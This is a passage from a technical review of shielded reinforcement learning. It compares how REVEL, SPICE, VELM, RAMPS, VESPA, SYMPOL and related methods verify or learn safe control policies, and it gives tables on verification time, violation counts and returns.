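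However, the network verifier's time is for a single proof, while the time for a shield update covers many. For each cut, REVEL fits two linear rules by gradient descent, and every gradient step needs a box of parameters that the verifier has proved safe, sometimes after several failed attempts. The REVEL paper does not report how many calls this takes, but suppose an update makes 10 cuts, takes 50 gradient steps for each rule and needs 3 attempts per step. That is 3,000 calls to the verifier, and 85 minutes allows 1.7 seconds for each. A tool that needs more than 1,800 seconds per call would be too slow. The comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that proofs about these networks took far longer than proofs about linear rules.

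Failing to find a proof within 30 minutes doesn't show that the networks were impossible to verify, because the tools might have succeeded with more time. Some of the networks may also have been unsafe, in which case no tool could have proved them safe. The claim takes up a single sentence, which doesn't name the tools or give the size of the networks.

The comparison also doesn't rule out a loop that verifies networks only occasionally. Running a half-hour proof after each of 100,000 steps would take almost six years, but REVEL doesn't prove its shields that often either. Five such proofs would take two and a half hours, while REVEL spent seven hours on shields for noisy-road-2d. If a tool could verify a network in half an hour, the designer could use the last verified network as the shield while training a new one.

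Such a loop would still need a way to handle failed proofs, because rejecting a network does not produce a safe one. *VESPA*, which verifies decision trees, retrains a rejected tree on the failures and verifies it again, for up to 11 rounds on the pole-balancing task. REVEL avoids this problem because its project step can always return the old shield.

The half-hour figure also reflects the tools of 2020, and current verifiers are much faster. However, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that policies have become larger and more expressive, which makes them harder to verify. A fair test today would run a modern network verifier and REVEL's symbolic verifier on the same tasks with the same time limit.

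### What makes a proof expensive

In REVEL's benchmarks, road-2d has twice as many position and speed variables as road, and its shield updates took roughly twice as long (19,492 seconds versus 9,401). Adding disturbances raised the time by 36% on road and 31% on road-2d, presumably because a wider range of next states leaves less room for the verifier's over-estimates.

The number of variables cannot explain why acc was so fast. Its state has two variables, distance and relative speed, yet its updates took less than a hundredth of the time for road. Anderson and colleagues attribute the short times on acc and pendulum to simpler safety properties, for which the verifier finds safe shields more quickly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the property for pendulum is a limit on angular speed and the property for road is also just a speed limit. The number of pieces in the environment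 model and the number of failed attempts before each proof may also contribute.

The verifier's work grows with the number of regions because it has to treat each one separately. In *VESPA*, the verifier starts with a box of possible start states and cuts it wherever the tree switches to a different action. It then moves each piece forward one step and cuts again. A tree with L leaves can cut a box into at most L pieces at each step, so one box can become as many as Lⁿ boxes after n steps, or almost ten million with only 5 leaves and 10 steps. The real number is usually much smaller because a small box touches few leaves. The verifier also discards duplicates and any box that lies inside another with the same action, which can't change the result. Earlier proofs for tree policies on the pole-balancing task covered only 10 steps.

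A longer horizon also gives over-estimates more time to grow. If a verifier's box becomes 5% too wide at every step, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps and 17,000 times too wide after 200. Whether this happens depends partly on the policy. For the car from the earlier sections, the policy a = 4 − 5v gives a next speed of 0.5v + 0.4 + ε, where the disturbance ε is between −0.01 and 0.01. Each step halves the width of an interval of speeds and then adds 0.02 for the disturbance, so the width settles at 0.04. Under a = 0, the width grows by 0.02 at every step. A policy that corrects deviations is therefore easier to verify, as long as the verifier tracks how the action depends on the speed.

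An invariant that holds for unlimited time removes the horizon from the calculation, but it is harder to find.

When a box becomes too wide for a proof, the usual remedy is to split it, and the number of variables matters most at this step. Cutting the range of every variable into four gives 16 boxes for two variables, 256 for four, and about 4.2 million for the eleven variables of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A verifier can avoid many of these cuts by splitting only where it needs to. To keep the over-estimates small on its mountain-car task, *VESPA* divided the range of a single variable, the starting position, into 16,384 intervals and verified each separately.

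The shape also affects the amount of splitting. Boxes fit the straight borders of a decision tree exactly but don't capture how variables change together. Zonotopes represent linear motion exactly, but when a border cuts through one, the resulting pieces are over-estimated. *VESPA* uses boxes for pole balancing and zonotopes for mountain-car, so no single shape is best even for these two small tasks.

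REVEL's ten tasks are too small and too varied to show how these effects combine in larger systems. Anderson acknowledges that REVEL and SPICE are difficult to apply to complex environments because they require so much computation. The last method in his thesis replaces most of the symbolic reasoning with neural networks. This lets the method handle larger tasks but weakens the guarantee.

### How often should the shield change?

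R is the easiest part of the formula to control. Fewer updates make the run shorter but keep each shield in use for longer. The agent remains safe because the old proof is still valid, but it may perform worse because the monitor keeps rejecting actions that a newer invariant would allow.

The right balance between shield updates and network training differs greatly between tasks. Computing one new shield takes as long as about 550,000 training steps on noisy-road-2d, more than five times the length of the whole run, but only about 1,000 steps on acc. Replacing the shield 100 times would only double the training time on acc but would take almost six days on noisy-road-2d. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless used five evenly spaced shield updates on every task.

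REVEL's convergence bound suggests that extra updates bring diminishing returns. The relevant term is σ√(1/T + ε), where T is the number of rounds, σ is the noise in the gradient estimates and ε here is the projection error. With ε = 0.04, the term falls from 0.49σ with 5 rounds to 0.30σ with 20 and 0.22σ with 100. Running 100 rounds requires five times as many proofs as running 20. These are values of a bound, not measured performance, but they show why a designer might spend computing time on better projections instead of more frequent ones.

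Very frequent updates could even do harm, because short rounds leave gradient training little time to recover what the network loses at each projection.

Instead of updating at fixed intervals, a designer could start an update when the shield begins to override the network often, which suggests that the invariant is restricting the network. On obstacle, where the best path never touches the box, this rule might trigger very few updates after the early exploration. The project step could also run on a second computer while training continues with the old shield. That would shorten the wait without reducing the computation, but the new shield would imitate a slightly older version of the network.

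### Proofs with parameters

Another way to save time is to reduce the computation each new shield needs. Feng and colleagues do this by proving a family of shields safe at once. The proof contains symbols for quantities that the agent does not know yet, and the software fills in their values during the run.

In one case study, a train has to stop before the end of a section of track whose slope is unknown. A train at speed v that can brake at a rate of at least b needs at most v²/2b of distance to stop. The proof covers every positive value of b, as long as the train can brake that hard. The brakes provide 4 metres per second squared, but the slope may reduce this by as much as 3, so the shield starts with b = 1. At 30 metres per second, it must then allow 450 metres for stopping. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by no more than 1, b rises to 3 and the distance falls to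 150 metres, which makes the shield much less restrictive without a new proof.

Feng and colleagues also require that every safe state remain safe when a bound is tightened. The shield can therefore change in the middle of an episode, whereas REVEL can change its shield only at a reset.

In all the case studies, agents with adaptive shields earned more reward than agents with fixed shields, and neither kind crashed. In the most extreme case, a robot looking for a bridge across a river at night could never determine the bridge's position with enough certainty to cross with a fixed shield. The guarantee is probabilistic because the bounds come from noisy measurements. The designer sets a limit on the total probability of a wrong bound. There were no crashes with a limit of one in ten million per episode, but in one train experiment with a limit of one in ten, the agent crashed an average of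 124 times during training.

This method changes the shield's assumptions about the environment, whereas REVEL changes the shield's policy. The same idea could still work for REVEL when the safe policies have a simple description. For the car without an engine limit, the safe linear rules form a parallelogram with known edges. Once someone has proved this, the project step only has to search the parallelogram for the rule closest to the network, without calling the verifier again. It would find a = 9.9 − 10v directly, whereas REVEL's moving boxes got stuck before reaching it. For most systems the whole safe set is harder to describe, so an expert would have to find a smaller family of policies that is useful and can be proved safe.

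### Shields prepared in advance

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot sees obstacles only when they are close, so its safety requirement keeps changing. The coarsest version of the method divides the robot's surroundings into 400 squares, any of which may be blocked. Preparing a shield for every combination of blocked squares would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ problems, so they prepare one shield for each single blocked square and combine the ones they need while the robot is moving.

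To combine shields, the algorithm keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can create dead ends. If the shield for one obstacle allows only a left turn and the shield for another allows only a right turn, no action remains. The algorithm therefore removes any action that could lead to such a state, and repeats this until no dead ends are left. This is faster than computing a new shield from scratch because the prepared shields have already ruled out many actions.

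Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 on the finest. Adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, while recomputing it was up to five times slower. Even adapting may be too slow for the robot, since each step in the model represents only a tenth of a second. In principle, the robot can use the old shield while it waits. The old shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle, so it keeps the robot inside an area known to be safe as long as the obstacles don't move. Corsi and colleagues also rely on this property when a new shield has no safe action for the robot's current position. They keep the old shield until the robot reaches a position that the new one covers. REVEL could use a similar rule on a machine that never resets.

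In these experiments the robot's policy had already finished training, and only the safety requirement changed. The shields also allow every action that is safe according to the grid model, so they don't need to be updated as a policy improves. This avoids REVEL's problem of an overcautious first shield, but it depends on having few variables. With 20 cells per variable, a grid has 8,000 cells for the robot's three variables (two for position and one for heading) and 64 million for a system with six.

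### Reusing the previous proof

In 2020, Anderson and colleagues suggested incremental verification as a way to reduce the computation needed for repeated proofs. An incremental verifier would keep the parts of an old proof that still apply and check only what has changed.

REVEL's piecewise policies seem well suited to reusing proofs. The shield for the car with the weak engine had one rule for low speeds and another for high speeds, each with its own one-step proof. If the next shield changes only the low-speed rule and keeps the same φ, the high-speed proof remains valid, so the verifier has half as much to check. The saving would be larger with more regions.

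REVEL's experiments used bounded-time proofs, which are harder to reuse. Changing the low-speed rule alters the speeds the car can reach at the next step, and therefore at every step after that. The verifier would have to check which of the old reachable sets still contain the new ones.

No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to verify symbolic policies incrementally. *VESPA* verifies each retrained tree again from the start states, although consecutive trees may have much in common. If incremental verification did work, the time saved could go toward more expressive shields instead of shorter runs, as Anderson and colleagues hoped. Such shields could imitate the network more closely and so lose less at each projection.

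## What if the environment model is not known in advance?

REVEL's safety proof holds only if the worst-case model P# includes every state that could follow an action. If P# omits a state that the environment can produce, the monitor may approve an action that takes the agent outside the invariant φ.

The car from the earlier sections shows how a wrong model can lead the monitor to approve an unsafe action. The car's speed changes to v' = v + 0.1a + ε, any speed above 1 is unsafe, and P# assumes that the disturbance ε is between −0.01 and 0.01. Suppose gusts of wind can raise ε to 0.03. At speed 0.9, the monitor approves an acceleration of 0.8 because it computes a next speed between 0.97 and 0.99, but the car may reach 1.01.

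The shield can fail too. The hand-written shield a = 4 − 5v stays safe even with a gust of 0.03, because the car's speed never goes from a value in φ to more than 0.93. But with a = 4.4 − 4.5v, which the project step found later, the same gust can take the car from speed 1 to 1.02. A shield that imitates a fast-driving network tends to end up close to the limit, so REVEL's improved shields can be more sensitive to an error in P# than the hand-written one.

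A designer can guard against such errors by making P# wider, but this restricts the agent. If P# allowed gusts of up to 0.1, the monitor would reject any positive acceleration at speed 0.9. For many machines, nobody knows how wide P# needs to be.

The REVEL paper lists the fixed model as a limitation, and later methods learn the model from data. They fit a formula that predicts the next state, estimate how wrong it can be, and treat every state within that error of the prediction as possible. As more data arrive, they refit the formula and rebuild the shield.

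### SPICE and weakest preconditions

Three of REVEL's four authors first dropped the assumption of a known model with SPICE, introduced in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022). In each round, the agent runs ten episodes in the real environment, fits a model to all the data so far, and trains its network on 70 episodes simulated with that model. From the second round on, a shield checks every action in the real environment.

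The shield works backwards from the safety requirement using a weakest precondition, which is the loosest condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For a program that adds 1 to a number, the weakest precondition for a positive output is that the input is greater than −1. In SPICE, the program is one time step of the environment, with a state and an action as inputs and the next state as output.

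Weakest preconditions are hard to compute for a complicated model. SPICE therefore replaces the model, near the current state x and the proposed action u, with a linear formula:

x' = Ax + Bu + c + Δ,

where each component of the unknown error Δ lies between −ε and ε.

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the same car, travelling at 0.9 and planning two steps ahead. Both of the next two speeds must be at most 1:

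- 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + ε₁ ≤ 1
- 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 1

In the worst case, both disturbances are 0.01, and the conditions become a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the network proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE searches for the pair of actions that satisfies both conditions and has a₀ as close to 1 as possible. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. SPICE carries out only the first action and repeats the calculation at the next step.

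The paper gives the answer as 0.8, which assumes a₁ cannot be negative. A car with brakes could accelerate at 0.9 and then brake at −0.1, so the right answer for that car is 0.9.

If the car in the example has no brakes, it can follow a safe two-step plan and still reach a state from which no safe two-step plan exists. After accelerating at 0.8, the car has a speed between 0.97 and 0.99. If the speed is above 0.98, the next two-step calculation requires a₀ + a₁ to be negative, which is impossible without brakes. SPICE then uses a simple backup controller, which cannot always keep the agent safe.

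The safe region around a box-shaped obstacle is not convex, so SPICE describes it as several overlapping convex pieces, such as "left of the box" and "below the box". With four pieces, a five-step plan could follow 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences of pieces, which is too many to check at every step. SPICE therefore requires the whole plan to stay in one piece and solves four quadratic programs, one for each piece. This rules out some safe plans, but the agent can still change pieces wherever two overlap.

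SPICE stores only the learned environment model and works out a safe action when it needs one, whereas REVEL stores a verified symbolic policy and its invariant.

Its guarantee is also weaker. If the true next state falls outside the predicted range with probability at most δ, the agent is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.001 and the five-step horizon in the experiments, the bound is 99.5%. The theorem assumes that a safe plan exists at every step, so it does not cover the backup controller.

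The paper also gives a formula for how accurate the model must be, but it cannot be right, because it would accept a model that is wrong 98% of the time as keeping the risk over five steps below 1%. Solving (1 − δ)⁵ ≥ 0.99 for the per-step error rate δ gives a maximum of about 0.2%.

### Violation counts that do not match

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on REVEL's ten tasks. The table compares SPICE's violations with those of CPO, the method that limits average harm, and also lists the CPO counts from the REVEL experiments.

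| Task | CPO, REVEL experiments | CPO, SPICE experiments | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 3.6 | 2,374 | 6 |
| obstacle | 1.0 | 708 | 2 |
| obstacle2 | 118.6 | 5,592 | 1,861 |
| car-racing | 22.4 | 2,047 | 1,169 |
| pendulum | 9,906 | 1,933 | 1,211 |
| acc | 673 | 684 | 286 |
| road-2d | 70.8 | 103 | 41 |
| noisy-road-2d | 0 | 286 | 31 |
| noisy-road | 8,526.4 | 0 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

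The paper reports that SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average. This figure comes from a geometric mean of the ratios for the eight tasks with violations, and two of them, mountain-car and obstacle, account for much of it. Without these two, the reduction is 64%. Across all tasks, SPICE had 4,607 violations in total and CPO had 13,727, which is about 66% fewer for SPICE.

On obstacle2, SPICE still had 1,861 violations, slightly more than the 1,773 of a version that replaces its shield with a neural network trained to predict danger. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the causes are the error in the linear formula and the short horizon. A robot moving fast towards the box may need more than five steps to steer away. But lengthening the horizon can also cause problems, because the model's error accumulates with every step. In some tasks, looking further ahead led to more violations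 because the quadratic program more often had no solution and the backup controller had to take over.

CPO's counts differ greatly between the two sets of experiments. On mountain-car, CPO's count was 3.6 in the REVEL experiments and 2,374 in the SPICE experiments, while on noisy-road it was 8,526 in the REVEL experiments and 0 in the SPICE experiments. The REVEL experiments used the CPO code from Safety Gym, a collection of test environments, lowered its limit on average harm to 1, and trained for a fixed number of steps. The SPICE experiments used the original CPO code and stopped each run after at most 48 hours. The SPICE paper doesn't report the number of steps or the limit on harm.

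Longer runs could explain the increases, but not why violations on noisy-road disappeared. The different code or a different limit probably matters too, though the papers don't give enough detail to tell. Comparing SPICE with CPO within one set of experiments is therefore more informative than comparing results across papers, but it still depends on how well CPO was set up.

### VELM and proofs for the whole task

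SPICE plans only a few steps ahead because its linear formula is accurate only near the current state. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) introduced VELM, which learns a formula that applies everywhere and then verifies a symbolic policy for the whole task.

VELM finds the formula by symbolic regression, which searches combinations of arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and state variables for one that fits the data. For a cart that balances a pole, it found that the cart's position increases by 0.02 times its velocity at each step. It also found longer formulas for the cart's velocity and the pole's movement. A verifier can follow such formulas over many more steps than it can follow a neural model.

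The formula is only approximate, so VELM adds an error range just wide enough to include every transition in its data. VELM uses this range as P#, but future errors may be larger. If 1,000 recorded errors and the next 200 errors all come from the same distribution, each of the 1,200 is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that a new error falls outside the range is 200/1,200, or 17%. The real chance is probably higher, because VELM chose the formula to fit the recorded data and an improving agent visits new states. When a transition falls outside the predicted range, VELM learns a new model.

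Next, VELM builds a symbolic policy that imitates the network. This policy is linear in the state but has a separate rule for each time step:

a = θₖ(t)·s + θ_b(t).

REVEL begins with a safe policy and keeps it safe at every gradient step, while VELM allows unsafe policies during its search. VELM minimises the policy's difference from the network plus a penalty for how far the reachable states extend into the unsafe region, and it raises the penalty's weight until the verifier finds no unsafe state. It estimates which way to move the parameters by changing them slightly in opposite directions and running the verifier on both versions. The search has no time limit and could in principle fail to finish, whereas REVEL can always return its old shield.

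The verifier produces a sequence of sets S₀, S₁, S₂, …, where Sᵢ contains every state the linear policy could reach after i steps. Together, these sets serve as φ. Suppose the car starts with a speed between 0 and 0.1 and the linear policy is a = 4 − 5v at every step. Then S₁ = [0.39, 0.46] and S₂ = [0.585, 0.64]. At time t, the shield accepts the network's action if all the predicted next states lie in one of the sets from S₀ to Sₜ₊₁. If the car starts at rest, the network may choose an acceleration between 4 and 4.5, which leads into S₁, or between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps the speed in S₀. REVEL's φ = [0, 1] would allow any acceleration from 0.1 to 9.9.

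VELM's safe region is a narrow corridor around the path of the linear policy. The linear policy imitates the network, and VELM builds a new corridor after each round of training, so the corridor restricts the network less than its narrowness suggests.

If the shield rejects an action, it uses the linear rule for the latest set that contains the current state. The proof requires this set to be no later than the current time t, but the published algorithm omits this condition. In a 100-step task, a car at time 10 might be in both S₁₀ and S₉₉. The algorithm would apply rule 99, and one step later the car might have no proved rule left. Restricting the choice to sets up to Sₜ repairs the proof.

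Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks, six of them from the REVEL and SPICE experiments. After the unprotected first round, VELM had almost no violations, and overall it had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. Its shield intervened less often than SPICE's on nine of the ten tasks. On the cart-and-pole task, it overrode the network in 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE's.

On nine tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as an unshielded agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The exception was LALO20, a model of a molecular network with seven state variables. The task starts close to the unsafe region, and the shield overrode the network in 49% of steps.

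Training VELM took less than 20 minutes on every task, with an average of 9% of the time spent learning models and 28% building shields. On obstacle2, VELM's shields took about 7 minutes to build, whereas REVEL's took 6 hours. The two experiments may have used different computers and run lengths, but VELM also has an easier problem, because it verifies one linear rule per time step, and only for the states that the policy reaches.

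VELM is the closest of these methods to REVEL, since it keeps a verified symbolic policy and replaces it as the network improves. Its theorem guarantees that the agent is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, and the guarantee covers the whole task instead of five steps. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 steps (δ = 0.001), the guaranteed probability is only about 90% after 100 steps.

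### One linear model for a walking robot

VELM's tasks follow fairly short equations and have at most seven state variables. Greg Anderson and Abhinav Verma, who co-wrote the REVEL paper, have since worked on much larger systems. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAMPS, which uses a single linear model for the whole state space.

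Few machines are linear, but adding variables can make their equations linear. Take a system with x' = 0.9x and y' = 0.5y + x², where x' and y' are the next values of x and y. The square makes it nonlinear. If we add a third variable z = x², we get the linear equations x' = 0.9x, y' = 0.5y + z and z' = 0.81z. This idea comes from Koopman operator theory. Most systems would need infinitely many extra variables for an exact result, so RAMPS trains a neural network to find a limited number that work well. A simpler version of RAMPS fits a linear model to the original variables.

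At each step, RAMPS solves a quadratic program much like SPICE's. It also uses a control barrier function, which measures the distance to the edge of the safe region, to limit how quickly the agent may approach that edge. With a decay rate of 0.5, the agent may use up at most half of the remaining distance in one step. The car at speed 0.9 is 0.1 below its limit, so after the next step it must still be at least 0.05 below the limit. Subtracting another 0.01 for the disturbance leaves a maximum predicted speed of 0.94, which allows an acceleration of 0.4.

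Looking several steps ahead matters because some actions take time to have an effect. The torque on a pendulum changes its angular speed at the next step but its angle only at the step after that, so a shield that checks an angle limit only one step ahead can't affect the angle it checks. RAMPS plans up to five steps ahead and chooses the longest horizon for which the quadratic program has a solution. If no horizon has one, a backup policy acts.

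RAMPS does not keep a symbolic policy. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe if the quadratic program has a solution at every step and the model's error never exceeds ε. Neither condition is guaranteed. In the walking tasks, the program had no solution in up to 2% of steps. RAMPS estimates ε from data not used to fit the model, which is sounder than VELM's method, but it uses a high percentile of the errors rather than the largest, so some errors can exceed ε.

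The resulting guarantee is weak over long runs. If ε is the 99th percentile of N observed errors, the theorem bounds the probability of a larger error at any step by

δ = 0.01 + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 · 2^(1/3) · N^(2/3)).

The probability of staying safe for K steps is then at least 1 − Kδ. With N = 10,000, δ is about 0.047, and the bound falls below zero at 22 steps. Even with unlimited data, the bound reaches zero at 100 steps. An error above ε does not necessarily cause an accident, so the real risk may be far lower, but the evidence for this is experimental.

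The next table shows the average number of violations during training. The second column gives the lowest count among three methods that limit a safety cost. PPO, like SAC, is a standard learning algorithm. "Failed" means training stopped or never produced a safe episode.

| Task | Best cost-based method | SPICE with Koopman model | RAMPS, plain linear, PPO | RAMPS, Koopman, PPO | RAMPS, Koopman, SAC |
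|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 87 | 69 | 53 | 25 |
| SafeHopper | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 | 49 |
| SafeCheetah | 122 | 169 | 7 | 26 | 21 |
| SafeAnt | 1,221 | failed | 162 | 111 | 242 |
| SafeHumanoid | 172 | failed | 137 | 154 | 11 |

SafeHumanoid has 348 state variables, far more than any task in the REVEL or VELM papers. The shield took less than half a millisecond per step on the tasks with reported times. When Ambadkar and colleagues tried VELM on the walking robots, it did not train stably and had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps, although they may not have found the best settings for a rival method.

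Without a margin for model error, RAMPS had violations continuously, whatever the other settings. But a larger margin also lowers reward. On SafeCheetah, the plain linear model had the fewest violations, but its larger error estimate led to bigger corrections and a lower reward than with the Koopman model.

*Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes Sparkd, another method based on Koopman models. Sparkd applies SPICE's weakest preconditions to the enlarged set of variables. It also changes what happens when no safe plan exists, by letting the plan break the safety limits at a very high penalty, provided that the first action stays within them. The quadratic program then always has a solution, but the algorithm has no fallback for when even the first action breaks a limit.

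Unless the whole plan is free of exceptions, Sparkd guarantees safety only for the next step, with probability at least 1 − δ. It can therefore approve an action after which an accident is unavoidable. REVEL's check against φ prevents this. Like SPICE and RAMPS, Sparkd has no stored symbolic policy that could take over.

Sparkd averaged 161 violations on SafeHopper, compared with 620 for the best cost-based method, and 96 on SafeCheetah, compared with 271. On car-racing it averaged 0.5, while SPICE had none. The original SPICE experiments reported 1,169 violations for SPICE on a task also called car-racing. The difference may be partly because Ambadkar and colleagues ended each episode at the first violation, so an agent could not collect many in a row. Their pendulum task also differs from REVEL's despite the shared name, since it limits the angle instead of the angular speed.

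### Learning the probabilities

Some recent shields allow a limited risk from the start and use data to estimate that risk. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study environments with finitely many states. They assume the designer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. In REVEL's terms, they take P# as given and learn P.

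The agent counts how often each action leads to each state and turns the counts into a range of probabilities for each outcome. The program PRISM then computes the risk of harm within a fixed number of steps, and the shield blocks actions whose risk is too high. The ranges and the set of blocked actions change as the agent collects more data.

Suppose an action's risk is known only to be between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the range may never narrow. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows the action, so the agent can learn more about the risk but may have an accident. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it takes about 500 attempts at one action in one state to get a range of plus or minus 10 percentage points that has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of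 being wrong.

This shield is a table of permitted actions and does not use a symbolic policy. It depends only on the current state, not on the risks the agent has already taken, so the total risk over a run can exceed the limit. The agent can also reach a state where every action is too risky, in which case the shield allows the actions closest to the safest one.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds the missing memory by giving the agent a risk budget, which limits future harm and is updated after every step. If the network's proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that seems safest. For example, if one action has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, another has 0 for both, and the budget is 0.5, the best policy chooses each with probability one half. A shield that could only permit or forbid actions would have to forbid the first one.

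PROSH needs no model of the environment because it directly learns to estimate the harm that follows each action. It also has no symbolic policy. Its guarantee limits only average harm, and the limit loosens as the learned estimate becomes less accurate. This makes it closer to CPO than to REVEL, although, like REVEL, it checks every action.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) sets its safety margins with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the size of past prediction errors to bound the next error. Its shield relies on these margins and on limits on how quickly the safety cost can change, so it does not need a symbolic policy or a proved invariant.

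### The unprotected first run

SPICE, VELM, RAMPS and Sparkd all exclude the first policy from their definition of safe exploration, because a shield requires a model learned from data. In SPICE, a random policy runs without a shield for the first ten episodes. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real car those episodes could be the most dangerous part of training.

The agent needs some prior knowledge to avoid this. Ambadkar and colleagues list three possible sources: an approximate model, recorded data from earlier runs, or a policy already known to be safe. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) uses a shield that starts from an approximate model and becomes more cautious where the model's predictions differ from what the robot does. In a test on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, learning required little human intervention.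 This is the only method described here that both adapts its model or shield to data and was tested on a physical machine.

Without a known model, the safety guarantee is also no longer certain. No finite amount of data can show that a gust of 0.03 will never occur, only that it is rare under the conditions where the agent collected the data. A shield makes the learned model harder to check, because it keeps the agent away from the states near the danger, where an error in the model would matter most.

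A designer who knows a wide but correct P# can avoid part of this loss. Suppose gusts physically cannot exceed 0.03, and a limit of 0.01 is later estimated from data. Every invariant proved for the wider range still holds for the narrower one, because narrowing the range adds no new possible next states. The agent can keep the original shield, whose guarantee is certain, and use the learned limit only where a small risk is acceptable. If the designer instead starts with the learned limit of 0.01 and a gust of 0.03 occurs, any proof that relied on the smaller limit has to be redone, and the car may already have broken the speed limit.

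## Is the conversion to a neural policy needed at all?

REVEL needs two kinds of policy because it trains a neural network and proves a symbolic program safe. Researchers have tried to do without the network by training the program directly, and to do without the program by verifying the network.

### Gradients for a decision tree

A decision tree is hard to train by gradients because a small change to a threshold usually leaves its action unchanged. Suppose a tree for the car from the earlier sections accelerates at 4.9 when the speed v is at most 0.5, and at 0 otherwise. For a car at speed 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 leaves the action at 0, so the gradient is zero. Raising it past 0.6 makes the action jump to 4.9.

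SYMPOL, the tree-training method of Marton and colleagues, uses one formula to act and a slightly different one to learn. For this tree, the action is

a = 4.9 · (1 − z) + 0 · z, with z = round(σ(v − τ)),

where τ is the threshold and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At speed 0.6, σ(0.1) is about 0.52, which rounds to 1, so the car doesn't accelerate. When SYMPOL computes the gradient, it leaves out the rounding. The slope of σ at this point is about 0.25, so the estimated effect of the threshold on the action is 4.9 × 0.25, or about 1.2. The true effect of a tiny change is zero, but the estimate has the right sign. If accelerating at speed 0.6 lowers the cost, training keeps raising the threshold until it passes 0.6 and the action changes.

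In a larger tree, a state variable must also be chosen for testing at each branching point. SYMPOL stores a weight for every variable at every branching point and tests the variable with the largest weight. It ignores this hard choice too when computing the gradient, so the weights can shift until a different variable has the largest one. The agent always acts with an ordinary tree, so nothing needs converting at the end.

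SYMPOL feeds these gradients into an unmodified version of PPO. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents this as SYMPOL's main difference from earlier ways of training symbolic policies. A neural critic still estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy doesn't use it. Trees are less stable to train than networks, since a change near the root can send many states down a different path. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience for each update as training goes on.

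The next table compares average returns. Higher is better, and the copied trees had a maximum depth of 8.

| Task | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Direct training avoids most of the loss from copying on Pendulum, but the network is still better there and far better on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land gently. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not be ideal for physical systems. One reason is that each leaf has a single fixed action. For the car, the fastest safe policy near the speed limit is a = 9.9 − 10v, which REVEL can write as one linear rule. A tree with a border at every tenth of the speed range must use a = −0.1 at all speeds above 0.9, because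 that is the highest safe value at speed 1. The car's speed then drifts between 0.90 and 0.99 instead of staying at 0.99.

### Retraining on the verifier's failures

SYMPOL proves nothing about the trees it trains. VESPA, most of whose developers also worked on SYMPOL, adds a verifier and uses its failed proofs to guide further training. It starts from a trained tree and repeats four steps:

1. Move boxes of states forward from the start states until one of them leaves the safe region or the time limit is reached.
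2. Take the part of the box that is outside the safe region, and trace it back through the recorded actions to find where the agent was several steps earlier.
3. Retrain the tree with PPO, starting half of the episodes in those earlier regions and half in ordinary start states.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it only if the proof has not become worse. Otherwise, discard it and retrain the old tree with a different random seed.

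Suppose a tree accelerates the car at 0.9 for all speeds from 0.8 to 0.95. VESPA assumes an environment without random disturbances, so the next speed is between 0.89 and 1.04. Speeds above 1 are failures, and a car that reaches them was going between 0.91 and 0.95 one step earlier. The tree can learn to accelerate less from an episode that begins at 0.93, but it would learn nothing from one that begins at 1.02, because the car has already broken the limit. A falling pole has to be corrected earlier, so VESPA goes back ten steps in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

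*VESPA* compares this loop with an otherwise identical one that starts every retraining episode in an ordinary start state.

| Result | Before retraining | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean steps proved, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: runs that exhausted the verifier's memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| CartPole: mean return, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
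| MountainCarContinuous: start positions proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
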